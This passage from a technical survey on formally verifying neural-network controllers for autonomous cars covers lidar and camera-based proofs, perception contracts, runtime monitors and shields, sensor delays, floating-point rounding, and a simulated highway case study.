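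Kresse and colleagues used the rule to choose the start set, so even the runs "without the rule" benefited from it. If the start set had included lost states, no repair could have succeeded. For a system without a known rule, someone would first have to find a start set from which safety is possible.

The changed commands lie mostly near the boundary of the lost states. The controller behaves exactly as before outside the changed cells. The correction needed about 129 extra lookup tables on average with the rule and about 211 without it.

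### What provability costs

After the repair, none of the five controllers crashed in 1,000 simulated drives, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The reward favours gentle acceleration and subtracts 2,000 for a crash, so avoiding crashes raises it sharply even if the driving does not improve in other respects. If a drive that ended in a crash scored about −2,000, the other drives must have averaged roughly 3,880 before the repair. On this rough estimate, the repair lowered the reward by less than 1% on drives that were already safe. The reward also leaves out much of what a driver would notice, such as travel time, and it penalises a large gap only above 200 m.

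Using this type of controller may itself lower the reward slightly. On a version of the spacecraft-docking problem, three controllers with policy cells had average rewards between 2.99 and 3.07 before repair, compared with 3.10 for the competition's ordinary network. ReachECO certified all three from a larger start set than the competition's, up to docking, which took more than 850 steps. It repaired two of them without lowering their reward and left the third unchanged. This shows how much the choice of controller can help, although it does not solve the competition's problem, which requires a proof for one particular network.

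Other studies provide less information about driving performance. Zhao and colleagues observed that their controllers usually respected the safety limits but could perform poorly in other ways, for example by not settling down. They tried to correct this by adding terms to the loss, tightening the safety requirement and limiting the commands. For the navigation benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues report whether each network could be verified and how long verification took, but not how efficiently the robot drives.

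A repair may also change commands that were harmless. Kresse and colleagues tested a steered car whose original controller avoided all obstacles in 1,000 simulated drives. The analysis still found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO obtained a proof within 42 seconds by changing the steering in 39 cells, some of which the simulated drives almost never entered. The original commands in those cells may have been dangerous in rare cases the simulations missed, or the over-approximation may have included states the car could never reach.

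## Networks that see images or lidar scans

The networks analysed so far receive a few numbers that belong to the car's state or follow from it by a known formula. In Christakis and colleagues' original example, the network also receives a lidar image, and the car's position and speed alone do not determine what that image looks like. It also depends on the surroundings and on the sensor. The control loop becomes

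x_next = f(x, π(h(x, e)))

where h is the sensor and e stands for everything outside the state that affects its reading, such as rain or lighting. Before an analysis can bound the network's output, it needs a set that contains every reading that can occur in the current states.

The analysis needs to know which images correspond to which states. The set of all possible images is too broad to be useful, because the network might then return any acceleration. Letting each pixel vary a little around a reference image hardly helps either. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change in the camera's angle can change every pixel, so the separate ranges would have to be very wide.

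### Calculating each lidar ray

For a lidar between flat walls, geometry provides this information. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, used it in an early experiment with the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car. The car drives along hallways with 90-degree turns, and its lidar measures distances along 1,081 rays. If a wall is d metres away at its nearest point, a ray at an angle φ to the shortest line to the wall travels

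d / cos φ

before it hits. With a wall 0.75 m away, a ray at 80° travels 4.32 m. If the car turns by one degree and the angle becomes 81°, the ray travels 4.79 m, which is 48 cm further. For a ray that points straight at the wall, the same turn changes the distance by a tenth of a millimetre. A small uncertainty about the car's heading therefore produces a wide range of readings for rays that run nearly parallel to a wall. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the analysis has to follow both cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

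Ivanov and colleagues studied a car whose neural network controls only the steering. The throttle is constant and the car reaches about 2.4 m/s, so they checked for collisions rather than violations of a speed limit. The car starts somewhere in a strip 20 cm wide and must stay at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds, long enough for one turn. They divided the strip into pieces at most 5 mm wide and analysed each with the tool Verisig.

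Verisig could handle only a small selection of the lidar rays. With 21 rays, it proved the property for 10 of 12 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. Each piece took 1.1 to 6.4 hours on average, depending on the network. With 41 rays, it verified 98 of 100 pieces for one of the smaller networks, and the other 2 were still running after 24 hours. With 61 rays, it proved nothing. Analyzing the network took only about a tenth of the running time, and the rest went to the car's motion and the lidar cases.

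Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car with all twelve 21-ray networks, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Each network made ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified hallway:

| Networks | Crashes, reflective surfaces covered | Crashes, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with a proof | 10 of 100 runs | 36 of 100 runs |
| 2 without a proof | 1 of 20 runs | 12 of 20 runs |

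Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving where few reflections occur. Their table supports this only weakly, because the two networks without a proof did as well in the covered hallway as those with one. In the unmodified hallway, a network with a proof crashed in all ten runs. The training method made a clearer difference there. Six networks trained with the TD3 algorithm crashed in 10 of 60 runs, while six trained with the older DDPG algorithm crashed in 38 of 60.

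The crashes came from rays that bounced off shiny surfaces and never returned to the sensor. A missing ray registers as open space. The formula's predictions were within 5 cm for more than 90% of the other rays, but the proofs assume that every ray returns, so they cover only an ideal lidar in a hallway without shiny surfaces. When the researchers deleted five rays near the turn in simulation, the network that had crashed in all ten real runs stayed safe in only 24% of simulated runs. They could not train a network that tolerated the missing rays.

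### One track segment at a time

*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) verifies safety on whole tracks, not just single turns. The tracks are built from five kinds of segment: a straight, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. For each kind, the paper proves that a car starting in a given entry region crosses the segment safely and ends in the entry region of any segment that could follow. The entry region acts like an inductive invariant that holds at the start of each segment, so the car is safe on a track of any length made of these segments.

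The car has a separate steering network for each kind of turn, and another network predicts from the lidar scan which kind of segment the car is in. This prediction is sometimes wrong because a sharp turn can look like a straight segment from far away. The proof also covers these errors.

The entry region is small. The car has to be 75 to 83 cm from the left wall, point along the track to within about a quarter of a degree, and drive at exactly 2.4 m/s. Because the controller runs only every tenth of a second, it may detect a new segment up to 25 cm late. Allowing for this delay raised the number of pieces per turn from 20 to 1,000. Each piece took between 6 and 12 hours on average, and the four turns together took about 36,500 hours of computation, which the researchers ran in parallel on 80 processor cores. The proof extends to new track layouts, but it assumes an ideal lidar, and the experiments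 took place only in simulation.

### A generated image in place of the camera

No simple formula gives the camera image of a street, so researchers train a second neural network, an image generator, to produce the image the camera would record in a given state. The generator and the controller together form one large network that turns a state into a command, and the methods from earlier sections apply to it.

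The first generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce pictures that resemble their training images. They receive the state and random numbers that add variety. A verifier has to cover a range of these numbers, although they correspond to no physical condition. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, object that the resulting set of images is far larger than the set the camera produces.

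The researchers' generator uses no random numbers, so it draws exactly one image for each state. It doesn't have to get every pixel right, because an error matters only if it changes the controller's command. To find the pixels that matter, the researchers blank out one patch of a real image at a time and measure how much the command changes. Training gives these pixels more weight and penalises any difference between the controller's commands for the real and generated images.

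The method was tested on a car in the CARLA simulator that approaches a stopped vehicle from 6 to 8 m away at a little over 6 m/s. The car must stop within 3.5 m of the vehicle without hitting it. The analysis settled 44% of the start set within the 800-second time limit and left the rest undecided. In a separate test on small parts of the start set, the generator and the controller caused on average 78% of the over-approximation, and the car's motion caused the rest.

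In this experiment, the new generator improved on a GAN mainly by making the system easier to verify. It made the bounds on the safety margin almost four times tighter, but its simulated drives were only slightly more realistic. They deviated from drives with CARLA's images by 4.5% of the state range, compared with 5.3% for the GAN.

A proof that assumes one image per state ignores every change in lighting or weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) includes such variation by giving the image generator both the state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, each within a stated range. The verifier covers all combinations of values within these ranges and lets the conditions change at every step.

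In their main test, a car has to stop before a stationary obstacle. A perception network estimates the distance from the image, and a controller combines this estimate with the true speed to choose a braking command 20 times a second. The researchers divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. The table compares their results with those that Cai, Fan and Bak published in 2025:

| Image generator | Verification by | Cells proved safe | Cells with a violation | Undecided |
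|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New generator, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

More than half of the safe greyscale cells needed backward analysis from the unsafe states. The greyscale problem took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. The colour problem had taken 550 hours when the results appeared, and only three of its undecided cells had been analysed.

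For the colour problem, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original perception network with one that is easier to verify. In ten hours, their method proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and 10 with one of the original size and type. But the simpler network's distance estimates are less accurate, with an average error of 38 cm compared with 17 cm for the larger network.

Both groups state that their guarantees hold only for the system with the generator in place of the camera, and both measured their generator's accuracy on simulated images. On a common scale of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, the new colour generator scored 0.82 and an earlier GAN scored 0.49. Even a score close to 1 would not show that the guarantees hold with the camera, because networks can be very sensitive to tiny changes in an image.

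### Images assembled from moving parts

In a simple simulator, an image consists of a background and a few parts that shift, turn or grow as the state changes. In car following, one such part would be the rear of the car ahead. The analysis can therefore calculate the images from the state instead of learning them.

Suppose that at a distance of d metres, the right edge of that car appears 900/d pixels from the centre of the image. The edge is 30 pixels from the centre at a distance of 30 m and 29.03 pixels at 31 m. Between these distances, only the thirtieth pixel on that side of the row changes. If the car has brightness 0.2 and the background 0.8, the pixel's brightness is

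0.2·c + 0.8·(1 − c), with c = 900/d − 29

Here c is the share of the pixel that the car covers, which falls from 1 at 30 m to 0.03 at 31 m. A straight line between these two values approximates c to within 0.01. The analysis can therefore bound the pixel's value above and below by linear functions of the distance and carry these bounds through the network with linear bound propagation. The bounds preserve the correlation between image and distance, which separate ranges for each pixel would lose.

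Estornell and colleagues calculate such bounds for each part of a scene and combine them according to which parts cover others. The combined bounds contain every image the simulator can draw for the given states. They tested the method on a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum and an arm with two joints, using colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels, or 30,000 network inputs. At that size, bounding the images for one set of states took 4 to 26 seconds. The computed sets stayed useful for several control steps but grew looser with each one, and they tended to be looser at higher resolutions.

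The guarantee covers the actual images these controllers receive, because the simulator draws them by the same rules. For a real road, someone would have to divide the scene into parts and describe how each one appears to the camera. The researchers consider their method best suited to simulation.

### Bounding the error instead of the image

Many driving systems work in two stages. A perception network estimates quantities such as the distance to the car ahead, and a controller uses only these estimates. The analysis then needs only a limit on how wrong the estimates can be, not the images themselves.

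A perception contract states this limit. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a rule M that assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. Given an inductive invariant, the contract has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state that satisfies the invariant, and in every environment considered, the perception network's estimate lies in M(x).
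- Correctness: whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives, the next state satisfies the invariant.

In the worked example, overestimating the speed only makes the car slower. If the network instead receives an estimate up to ε m/s too low, it brakes too little. At a true speed of 30 m/s, the next speed can then be as high as 29 + 0.5ε, so the invariant "at most 30 m/s" holds for underestimates of up to 2 m/s. The contract can allow larger errors at lower speeds. Up to 28 m/s, any estimate is safe because the network never returns more than 2 m/s². Between 28 and 30 m/s, the estimate may be too low by up to 32 − v, where v is the true speed.

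The correctness condition involves no images, so the methods from earlier sections can prove it. Conformance must hold for every image the camera might take, but Miao and colleagues explain that researchers check it on recorded data because perception depends on the environment in complex ways.

A contract is also useful while the car is driving if it is inverted, so that it maps an estimate to a set of possible true values. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned such a mapping from data, with sets that contain the true value with high probability. A quadcopter that used the mapping landed safely on its pad, while one without it did not.

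Miao and colleagues applied a similar rule to simulated cruise control that used a camera and two neural networks, YOLO to detect the car ahead and LaneNet to detect the lane. Their system infers a set of possible true states from each estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one, such as the one with the shortest gap. The original system violated safety in 45 scenarios, often in bad weather. The correction made 33 of these safe, and the corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average. The researchers link the other 12 to failures of conformance, in which the true state was outside the inferred set. Because the rule comes from data, the results show an improvement in these tests but do not prove that the system is safe.

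### Reachability with wrong estimates

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the estimated state equals the true state plus an error within fixed bounds, and that the error is always the most harmful one possible. Their method works backwards in time on a grid of states. For each state, it computes how close to failure the worst sequence of errors could bring the system. The grid makes the result a numerical approximation and limits the method to systems with few state variables.

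In one of their tests, an aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering. The researchers measured the network's errors on a set of simulated images and chose bounds that contained a given share of them. With bounds that contained 99.68% of the errors, the researchers could prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds. With bounds that contained 99.7%, the proof failed, although it still worked for other settings of the steering formula.

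The bounds cover 99.68% of the test images, leaving about one in 300 outside them. Once an error outside the bounds occurs, the proof no longer applies, though the aircraft may still stay on the runway.

In their other test, a neural network steers a rover around obstacles in the dark. The error in the rover's position estimate grows by up to 10 cm per second in each direction until the rover switches on its headlights. The researchers used the α,β-CROWN verifier to bound the network's commands at 100 million grid points, which took about 30 minutes. They then used these bounds to derive how long the rover can safely drive without light. When they ran random simulations of the same rover with a conventional controller, even 10,000 simulated drives from every grid state missed many of the unsafe states that the analysis found.

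The guarantee applies to any sensor whose errors stay within the bounds. As before, checking whether a particular camera meets this condition requires data.

### Can anyone specify all images of a road?

One objection is that nobody will ever list everything a camera might see on a road, so any proof that relies on such a list rests on a false assumption. The F1/10 experiments support this objection, because the model left out one property of the walls and the real car crashed repeatedly with networks that had passed verification.

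Miao and colleagues reply that experts can name the most important factors, such as fog and rain, and that the guarantee then covers those factors. This makes the scope of the proof clear, but it doesn't protect against a factor the experts forgot.

Another reply is that the proof can leave out the images, because many different images lead to the same estimate or the same command. A limit on the error is much simpler to specify than a set of images. Lin and colleagues add that one can always choose a limit wide enough to contain every error that occurs in use, though this makes the analysis more cautious. This works for errors that grow gradually, like the rover's, but works badly when the network misses an object altogether. In one of Miao and colleagues' bad-weather scenes, the network did not detect the car ahead. A limit wide enough for that error would have to allow for a car just ahead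 whenever the road looks empty, and the controller could then hardly ever accelerate.

One can also test a sample of images and bound the fraction that violate the contract, instead of proving that none do. If 3,000 independently sampled images all satisfy the contract, then with 95% confidence fewer than about one image in 1,000 violates it. But a camera that takes 20 images a second takes 1,000 in less than a minute, so this guarantee is weak for driving. It also applies only to images like those in the sample, so if the sample contains no snow, the guarantee doesn't cover images with snow.

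None of these studies proves that a car is safe whatever its camera or lidar picks up, so the objection is right about real sensors. The proofs are still useful because they show how accurate perception has to be and in which states. In the worked example, the speed estimate matters only between 28 and 30 m/s, so engineers could collect most of their test images at those speeds.

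## From the proved model to the car on the road

The program that applies the network's acceleration can also limit it. In the worked example, the program could apply the smaller of the network's acceleration and 30 − v. The next speed is then at most v + (30 − v) = 30 m/s, whatever the network returns. This proves that the car stays within the speed limit on drives of any length, without analyzing the network.

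An automatic analysis of the program still needs a suitable abstract domain. With plain intervals, speeds from 0 to 30 m/s give a cap between 0 and 30 m/s², and adding the upper ends gives a bound of 60 m/s. Polyhedra can represent the constraint that v + a is at most 30, which is enough for the proof. The cap doesn't affect the driving, because this network's acceleration is below 30 − v at every speed up to 30 m/s.

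The car in the cruise-control benchmark needs a different cap, because its actual acceleration a lags behind the command c. The quantity to limit is v + a/2. The speed v rises at the rate a, and a/2 changes at the rate c − a, less a little for drag. The two a terms cancel, so v + a/2 rises at a rate of at most c. If it starts at or below 30, the program can keep it there by limiting each command to

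c ≤ (30 − v − a/2) / 0.1

where 0.1 s is the control period. The speed then stays within the limit too, because it could pass 30 m/s only while a is positive, and v + a/2 would then exceed 30. The car in the first section that passed an open-loop check and still broke the limit was driving at 29.5 m/s and accelerating at 2 m/s², so its v + a/2 was already 30.5. The price of this cap is one more measurement, the car's actual acceleration.

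For a speed limit alone, a cap is therefore much simpler than any analysis of the network.

### When the cap depends on distance

A car can obey a speed limit just by ceasing to accelerate in time, but to keep its distance from the car ahead it may have to brake hard, and it may have to start braking long before the current gap looks dangerous.

*CESAR* (2023) describes a method that derives such rules automatically, with the example of a train that must stop before a fixed point. The train may always brake, but it may accelerate only if enough track remains. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s, can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², and makes a decision every second. Braking immediately takes 200 m. Accelerating for one second and then braking takes 20.5 + 220.5 = 241 m. With 230 m left, the train must therefore brake now, although the point is more than eleven seconds away at its current speed.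 With 190 m left, it can no longer stop in time.

In traffic, the rule also depends on what other drivers might do, so someone has to derive it from a model of all the vehicles involved. The program then has to apply the rule to every command.

### Monitors derived from a proof

ModelPlex, which turns a proved control envelope into a formula, was originally meant for checking a controller's commands while it runs. A monitoring program evaluates the formula each time the controller chooses a command. If the formula is false, the program replaces the command with one from a fallback controller, such as full braking.

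For the simple car that chooses its velocity directly, Prebet and colleagues give the monitor as

new p = p, and p + T·(new v) > 0, and new t = 0

The middle condition comes from the envelope. The other two catch software faults in which the controller overwrites the measured position or fails to reset the clock.

A monitor works with a network of any size, because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs. But the car needs a fallback that is always available, and the guarantee holds only while the surroundings behave as the model assumes. Proving the network in advance, as VerSAILLE does, removes the need for a fallback and reveals faults that simulation misses. Engineers can combine the two. For example, the network that Teuber and colleagues retrained needs a backup brake only at very small gaps.

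A monitor that often intervenes can make the car drive badly. *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* describes a 2022 cruise-control experiment in which a network without a filter broke the safety constraints. Adding a filter that corrected the network's commands kept the car safe but worsened its performance over 20-second drives. The alternative is to include the correction during training, so the network learns to drive with it.

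### Limits inside the network

ConstraintNet, which Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020) present in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, builds the correction into the network's last layer. Besides the usual measurements, the network receives the lowest and highest safe accelerations at that moment. Its earlier layers produce two numbers, which the last layer converts into positive weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1. The output is

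a = w₁·(lowest safe acceleration) + w₂·(highest safe acceleration)

If the safe range is −4 to 1 m/s² and the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the output is 0 m/s². No choice of weights can take the output outside the range, so the limit holds before, during and after training. However, the weights never reach exactly 0 or 1, so the network can come arbitrarily close to full braking but never command it exactly.

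The proof shows that the network's output stays within the supplied range, but the drive is safe only if whoever supplies that range gets it right. For a car-following controller, Brosowsky and colleagues propose to calculate the highest safe acceleration by assuming that the car ahead keeps its current acceleration. If that car brakes hard a moment later, the calculated range may have allowed too much acceleration. The paper reports no driving experiments with this controller.

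### Looking a few steps ahead

A program can also simulate the next few moves and intervene if they end in a crash. Christakis and colleagues added such code to Racetrack. The code calls the network one or three extra times per move. If the simulated path hits an obstacle, it reverses the direction of the acceleration the network just chose.

Some starts that had failed could be verified with the extra code, but a few that passed with one extra call failed with three. With one extra call, the analysis took more than two and a half times as long per start. The network's share of that time fell from 45% to 15%, so most of the added time went to the surrounding program.

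Reversing the acceleration is a rule of thumb with no proof behind it, unlike the fallback in a proved envelope. A short lookahead can also detect a crash too late to prevent it. The car from the braking-distance example, closing at 20 m/s, needs 25 m to avoid a collision. A program that simulates the next four control periods of 0.1 s each, with the car coasting, predicts a crash only when the gap has shrunk to 8 m.

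### A delayed speed reading

All these safeguards use measurements, which take time to arrive. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues list timing uncertainty and imperfect perception among the practical limits of autonomous systems.

In the worked example, suppose the network receives the speed from two steps earlier. The next speed is then the current speed plus a(old speed). A car that has been accelerating steadily and is now at 20 m/s reaches 22, 24, 26, 28, 30 and 31 m/s in the next six seconds. At 30 m/s, the network receives a reading of 26 and returns 1 m/s². The car therefore breaks the limit by reaching 31 m/s, and it stays at that speed for another second before slowing down. Every allowed starting speed leads to the same peak. With a delay of one step, the peak is 29 m/s and the limit holds.

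The earlier proof fails because "the speed is at most 30 m/s" is no longer inductive. The next speed now also depends on an older speed, so the closed loop's state must include the last three speeds and the invariant must relate them.

A cap that uses the delayed reading fails too. At a true speed of 30 m/s and a reading of 26, it permits an acceleration of 4 m/s². A stricter cap, which limits the acceleration to 26 minus the reading, keeps the speed at or below 30, because the car gains at most 2 m/s per step and so its true speed is at most 4 m/s above the reading. But the car then reaches 30 m/s, brakes to 18, accelerates back to 30, and repeats this every eleven seconds.

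A better program stores its last two commands. In the model, adding them to the old reading gives the current speed, so the original cap works again. On a real car, wind, slopes and brakes that respond differently than expected would introduce errors into this sum, so the cap would need a margin.

### Rounding

Most proofs about networks use real numbers, while a car's computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, because the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 back to 2⁵³. If it subtracts before adding 1, the result is 1. A network adds up many numbers, and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware and software that run it.

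*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) showed that ignoring rounding can invalidate verification results, by finding inputs that violated properties a verifier had declared proved. Many verifiers now allow for rounding in their own calculations, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this is not enough. A verifier can correctly bound the output of the network as a mathematical function and still fail to bound what the deployed network computes. The paper demonstrates this with image classifiers deliberately built to behave differently depending on the precision or the order of additions. Every verifier tested missed at least some of the hidden behaviour. The result shows what an attacker could do, but not how often ordinary networks go wrong.

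A small error in a control loop matters if the proof leaves no margin for it. In the worked example, "speed is at most 30 m/s" and "speed is at most 28 m/s" are both suitable invariants in exact arithmetic. From speeds of at most 30 m/s, the next speed is at most 29, so the first invariant still holds with an error of up to 1 m/s² in the acceleration. But from 28 m/s, the next speed is exactly 28, so any upward error breaks the second.

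*Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* points out that closed-loop analyses often leave out the rounding that embedded computers introduce. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) address this for unlimited time in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*. In their introductory example, a robot at distance p from a wall can only stop or move towards it. In theory, the robot never hits the wall if it always chooses a velocity v with p − T·v ≥ 0. But when p is 0, even a tiny forward error causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the same error can recur at every step and gradually push the robot forward. The robot needs to be able to back away, so that it can choose v with p − T·(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest possible error.

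The method treats control as a game in which one player chooses the commands and the other chooses the errors within given bounds. A control envelope is robust if the first player can always keep the system safe. For cruise control, the researchers found that the original VerSAILLE study's envelope, with its continuous range of accelerations, was not robust to errors in the command. The braking-distance rule suggests why. At a closing speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 25.1 m, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops closing in after 25 m, but one that brakes at 7.9 m/s² needs 25.3 m. The researchers modified the envelope and proved it safe under bounded errors.

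Teuber, Lohar and Beckert then had to produce code that respects the bound. Verifying a network in low-precision arithmetic is PSPACE-hard, and such problems are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones. They therefore verify the real-number network with an allowance for errors, and use a separate tool, Daisy, to choose enough digits for each variable to stay within that allowance. The code uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. With ten binary digits after the point, for example, cutting off the rest changes a number by less than 0.001. The resulting proof holds for unlimited time and covers the code's arithmetic, as long as the sensors and brakes stay within their own error bounds.

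Another option is to avoid such arithmetic in the controller. The lookup-table controllers that Kresse and colleagues repair need no floating-point multiplication.

### The highway case study

A 2025 case study shows how to combine such a proof with a monitor and a simulator. The ABZ conference on formal methods had challenged researchers to verify a neural network that drives a car on a simulated highway. Prebet and colleagues modelled the car and one other on a single straight lane, both driving at speeds from 0 to a maximum V. The other car may accelerate and brake freely within fixed limits. The controller sets the acceleration at least once every T seconds, at irregular intervals, and the controlled car's brakes may be weaker than the other car's.

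If the controlled car is behind, it may choose an acceleration a only if

gap > L + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B) + (a/b + 1)·(½aT² + vT)

Here v is the car's own speed, u the speed of the car ahead, b the braking the car can always rely on, and B the strongest braking of the car ahead. The model measures the gap between the same points on both cars, so L is a car's length. The middle terms compare the two cars' stopping distances. The last term covers the distance driven before the next decision and the longer braking distance from the new speed. If the car brakes at b or harder, the last term drops out. A separate case covers cars that stop before the next decision.

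With both cars at 30 m/s, L = 5 m, T = 1 s and b = 5 m/s², the rule requires these gaps:

| Chosen action | Car ahead brakes at up to 5 m/s² | Car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 5 m | 38.75 m |
| Keep the speed | 35 m | 68.75 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 70 m | 103.75 m |

The assumption about the other car's brakes alone adds almost 34 m. A mirrored rule covers the case where the controlled car is ahead and must avoid being hit from behind. KeYmaera X verified that both rules prevent collisions no matter how long the cars drive. The model allows for late decisions, but it assumes that each decision uses current measurements and takes effect immediately.

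The network chooses between braking, keeping the speed and accelerating. The first network, with two layers of 256 ReLU units, had no crashes in 1,000 simulated drives. The verifier NCubeV, an updated version of N³V, still found thousands of regions in which the network's choice violates the rule. Prebet and colleagues started new simulations from these regions, and many ended in crashes.

They then trained a second, smaller network. During training, most drives began in states where a crash could be avoided, and each of the other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision.

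| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 layers of 256 units | 2 layers of 16 units |
| Cars in the verified scenario | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions with unsafe choices | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found, ordinary simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found, car ahead makes an emergency stop | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The second network had also driven 1,000 times without a crash, even behind a car that braked hard. The crash counts do not show which network is safer, because the scenarios differ and the simulations deliberately started from dangerous states. Neither network passed, so the study's safety proof covers only the rule.

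The rule still made the first network usable. Prebet and colleagues tested two safeguards based on it. A monitor replaces every forbidden choice with braking. A shield instead selects the permitted action that the network rates highest. The table gives the average reward and the share of 1,000 drives that ended in a crash:

| Car ahead | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
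| Ordinary simulated traffic | 17.63, 0% | 16.72, 0% | 17.63, 0% |
| Emergency stop | 5.44, 99.6% | 16.47, 0% | 16.47, 0% |

In ordinary traffic, the shield did not lower the reward, while the monitor lowered it by about 5%. These drives all started in states from which the rule can guarantee safety. The monitor was written in Python, without the verified code generation that the method can provide. The researchers also had to relax the shield's check of the speed range because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the specified limits.

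### When the model and the simulator disagree

That was one of several mismatches between the written specification, which the proof follows, and the simulator, highway-env. In the simulator's original setting, "brake" lowers a target speed by one step. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s accelerates when the network chooses "brake", because the new target is 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues changed this setting and trained their networks from scratch, since the proof would not have applied to the original networks.

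The simulated traffic was also too gentle. The program controlling the other cars was designed to study congestion, and those cars rarely brake hard. The first network therefore had little chance to learn about emergency stops. It also learned with full braking power, although the specification allows for weaker brakes.

The third mismatch produced crashes that should have been impossible. In 181 of the second network's crashes in ordinary traffic, and 40 of those behind a braking car, even an emergency stop by the controlled car ended in a simulated collision. The cause was the Euler method, which moves each car at its old speed for a whole time step. As a result, a car that brakes from speed v to a stop travels v·h/2 too far, where h is the length of the step. At 30 m/s, this error is 1.5 m with ten steps per second and 15 cm with a hundred. With a hundred steps per second, the spurious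 collisions disappeared, but almost all of the crashes that the network caused remained.

Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct and the simulator as wrong because the specification supported the model. They note that projects without such a document may have no way to decide which is right. A real car adds a further comparison, between the model and the road, which no document can settle.

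### Rules and evidence for cars in service

Prebet and colleagues used only simulated cars. Ivanov and colleagues used a real car in their lidar experiments, but it was a small racer in a hallway. Neither study covers a road vehicle in service, and neither do the more recent proofs for cruise control.

Car makers follow standards such as ISO 26262 on functional safety, which call for verification and validation. Brosowsky and colleagues, most of whom worked at Porsche, wrote in 2020 that these guidelines are difficult to apply to neural networks, and that the usual practice is to evaluate a network on separate test data. The cruise-control standard ISO 15622 limits how hard the system may brake at a given speed, so a proof that relies on full braking may not apply to a cruise controller that must obey this limit.

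Some rules for automated driving resemble the conditions in the proofs. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, requires automated lane-keeping systems to avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in if the other car's movement meets certain conditions and the time to collision exceeds r/12 + 0.35 seconds, where r is the closing speed in m/s. Multiplying by r gives a gap of r²/12 + 0.35r, which is the braking distance at 6 m/s² plus the distance covered in 0.35 s. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the gap is about 40 m. Authorities check compliance with audits and with tests on tracks and roads, and the regulation does not require a mathematical proof.

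Operators of driverless cars mainly offer statistics as evidence of safety. Waymo, for example, publishes comparisons in which its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. These statistics reflect the effects of everything the proofs leave out, such as real sensors, delays, rounding, worn brakes and other people's driving.

A failure rate measured on the road is an average over past roads, weather and software versions. If a particular kind of failure had never occurred in 300 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one in 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. After a software change, it is also unclear how much of the old evidence still applies, whereas engineers can repeat a proof for a retrained network in hours if the network is small enough.

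A low average can also hide failures in unusual situations. For example, a car may handle ordinary traffic well but drive into a construction closure. A proof like the one for the highway case study would not rule this out either, because its model contains only two cars and a straight lane.
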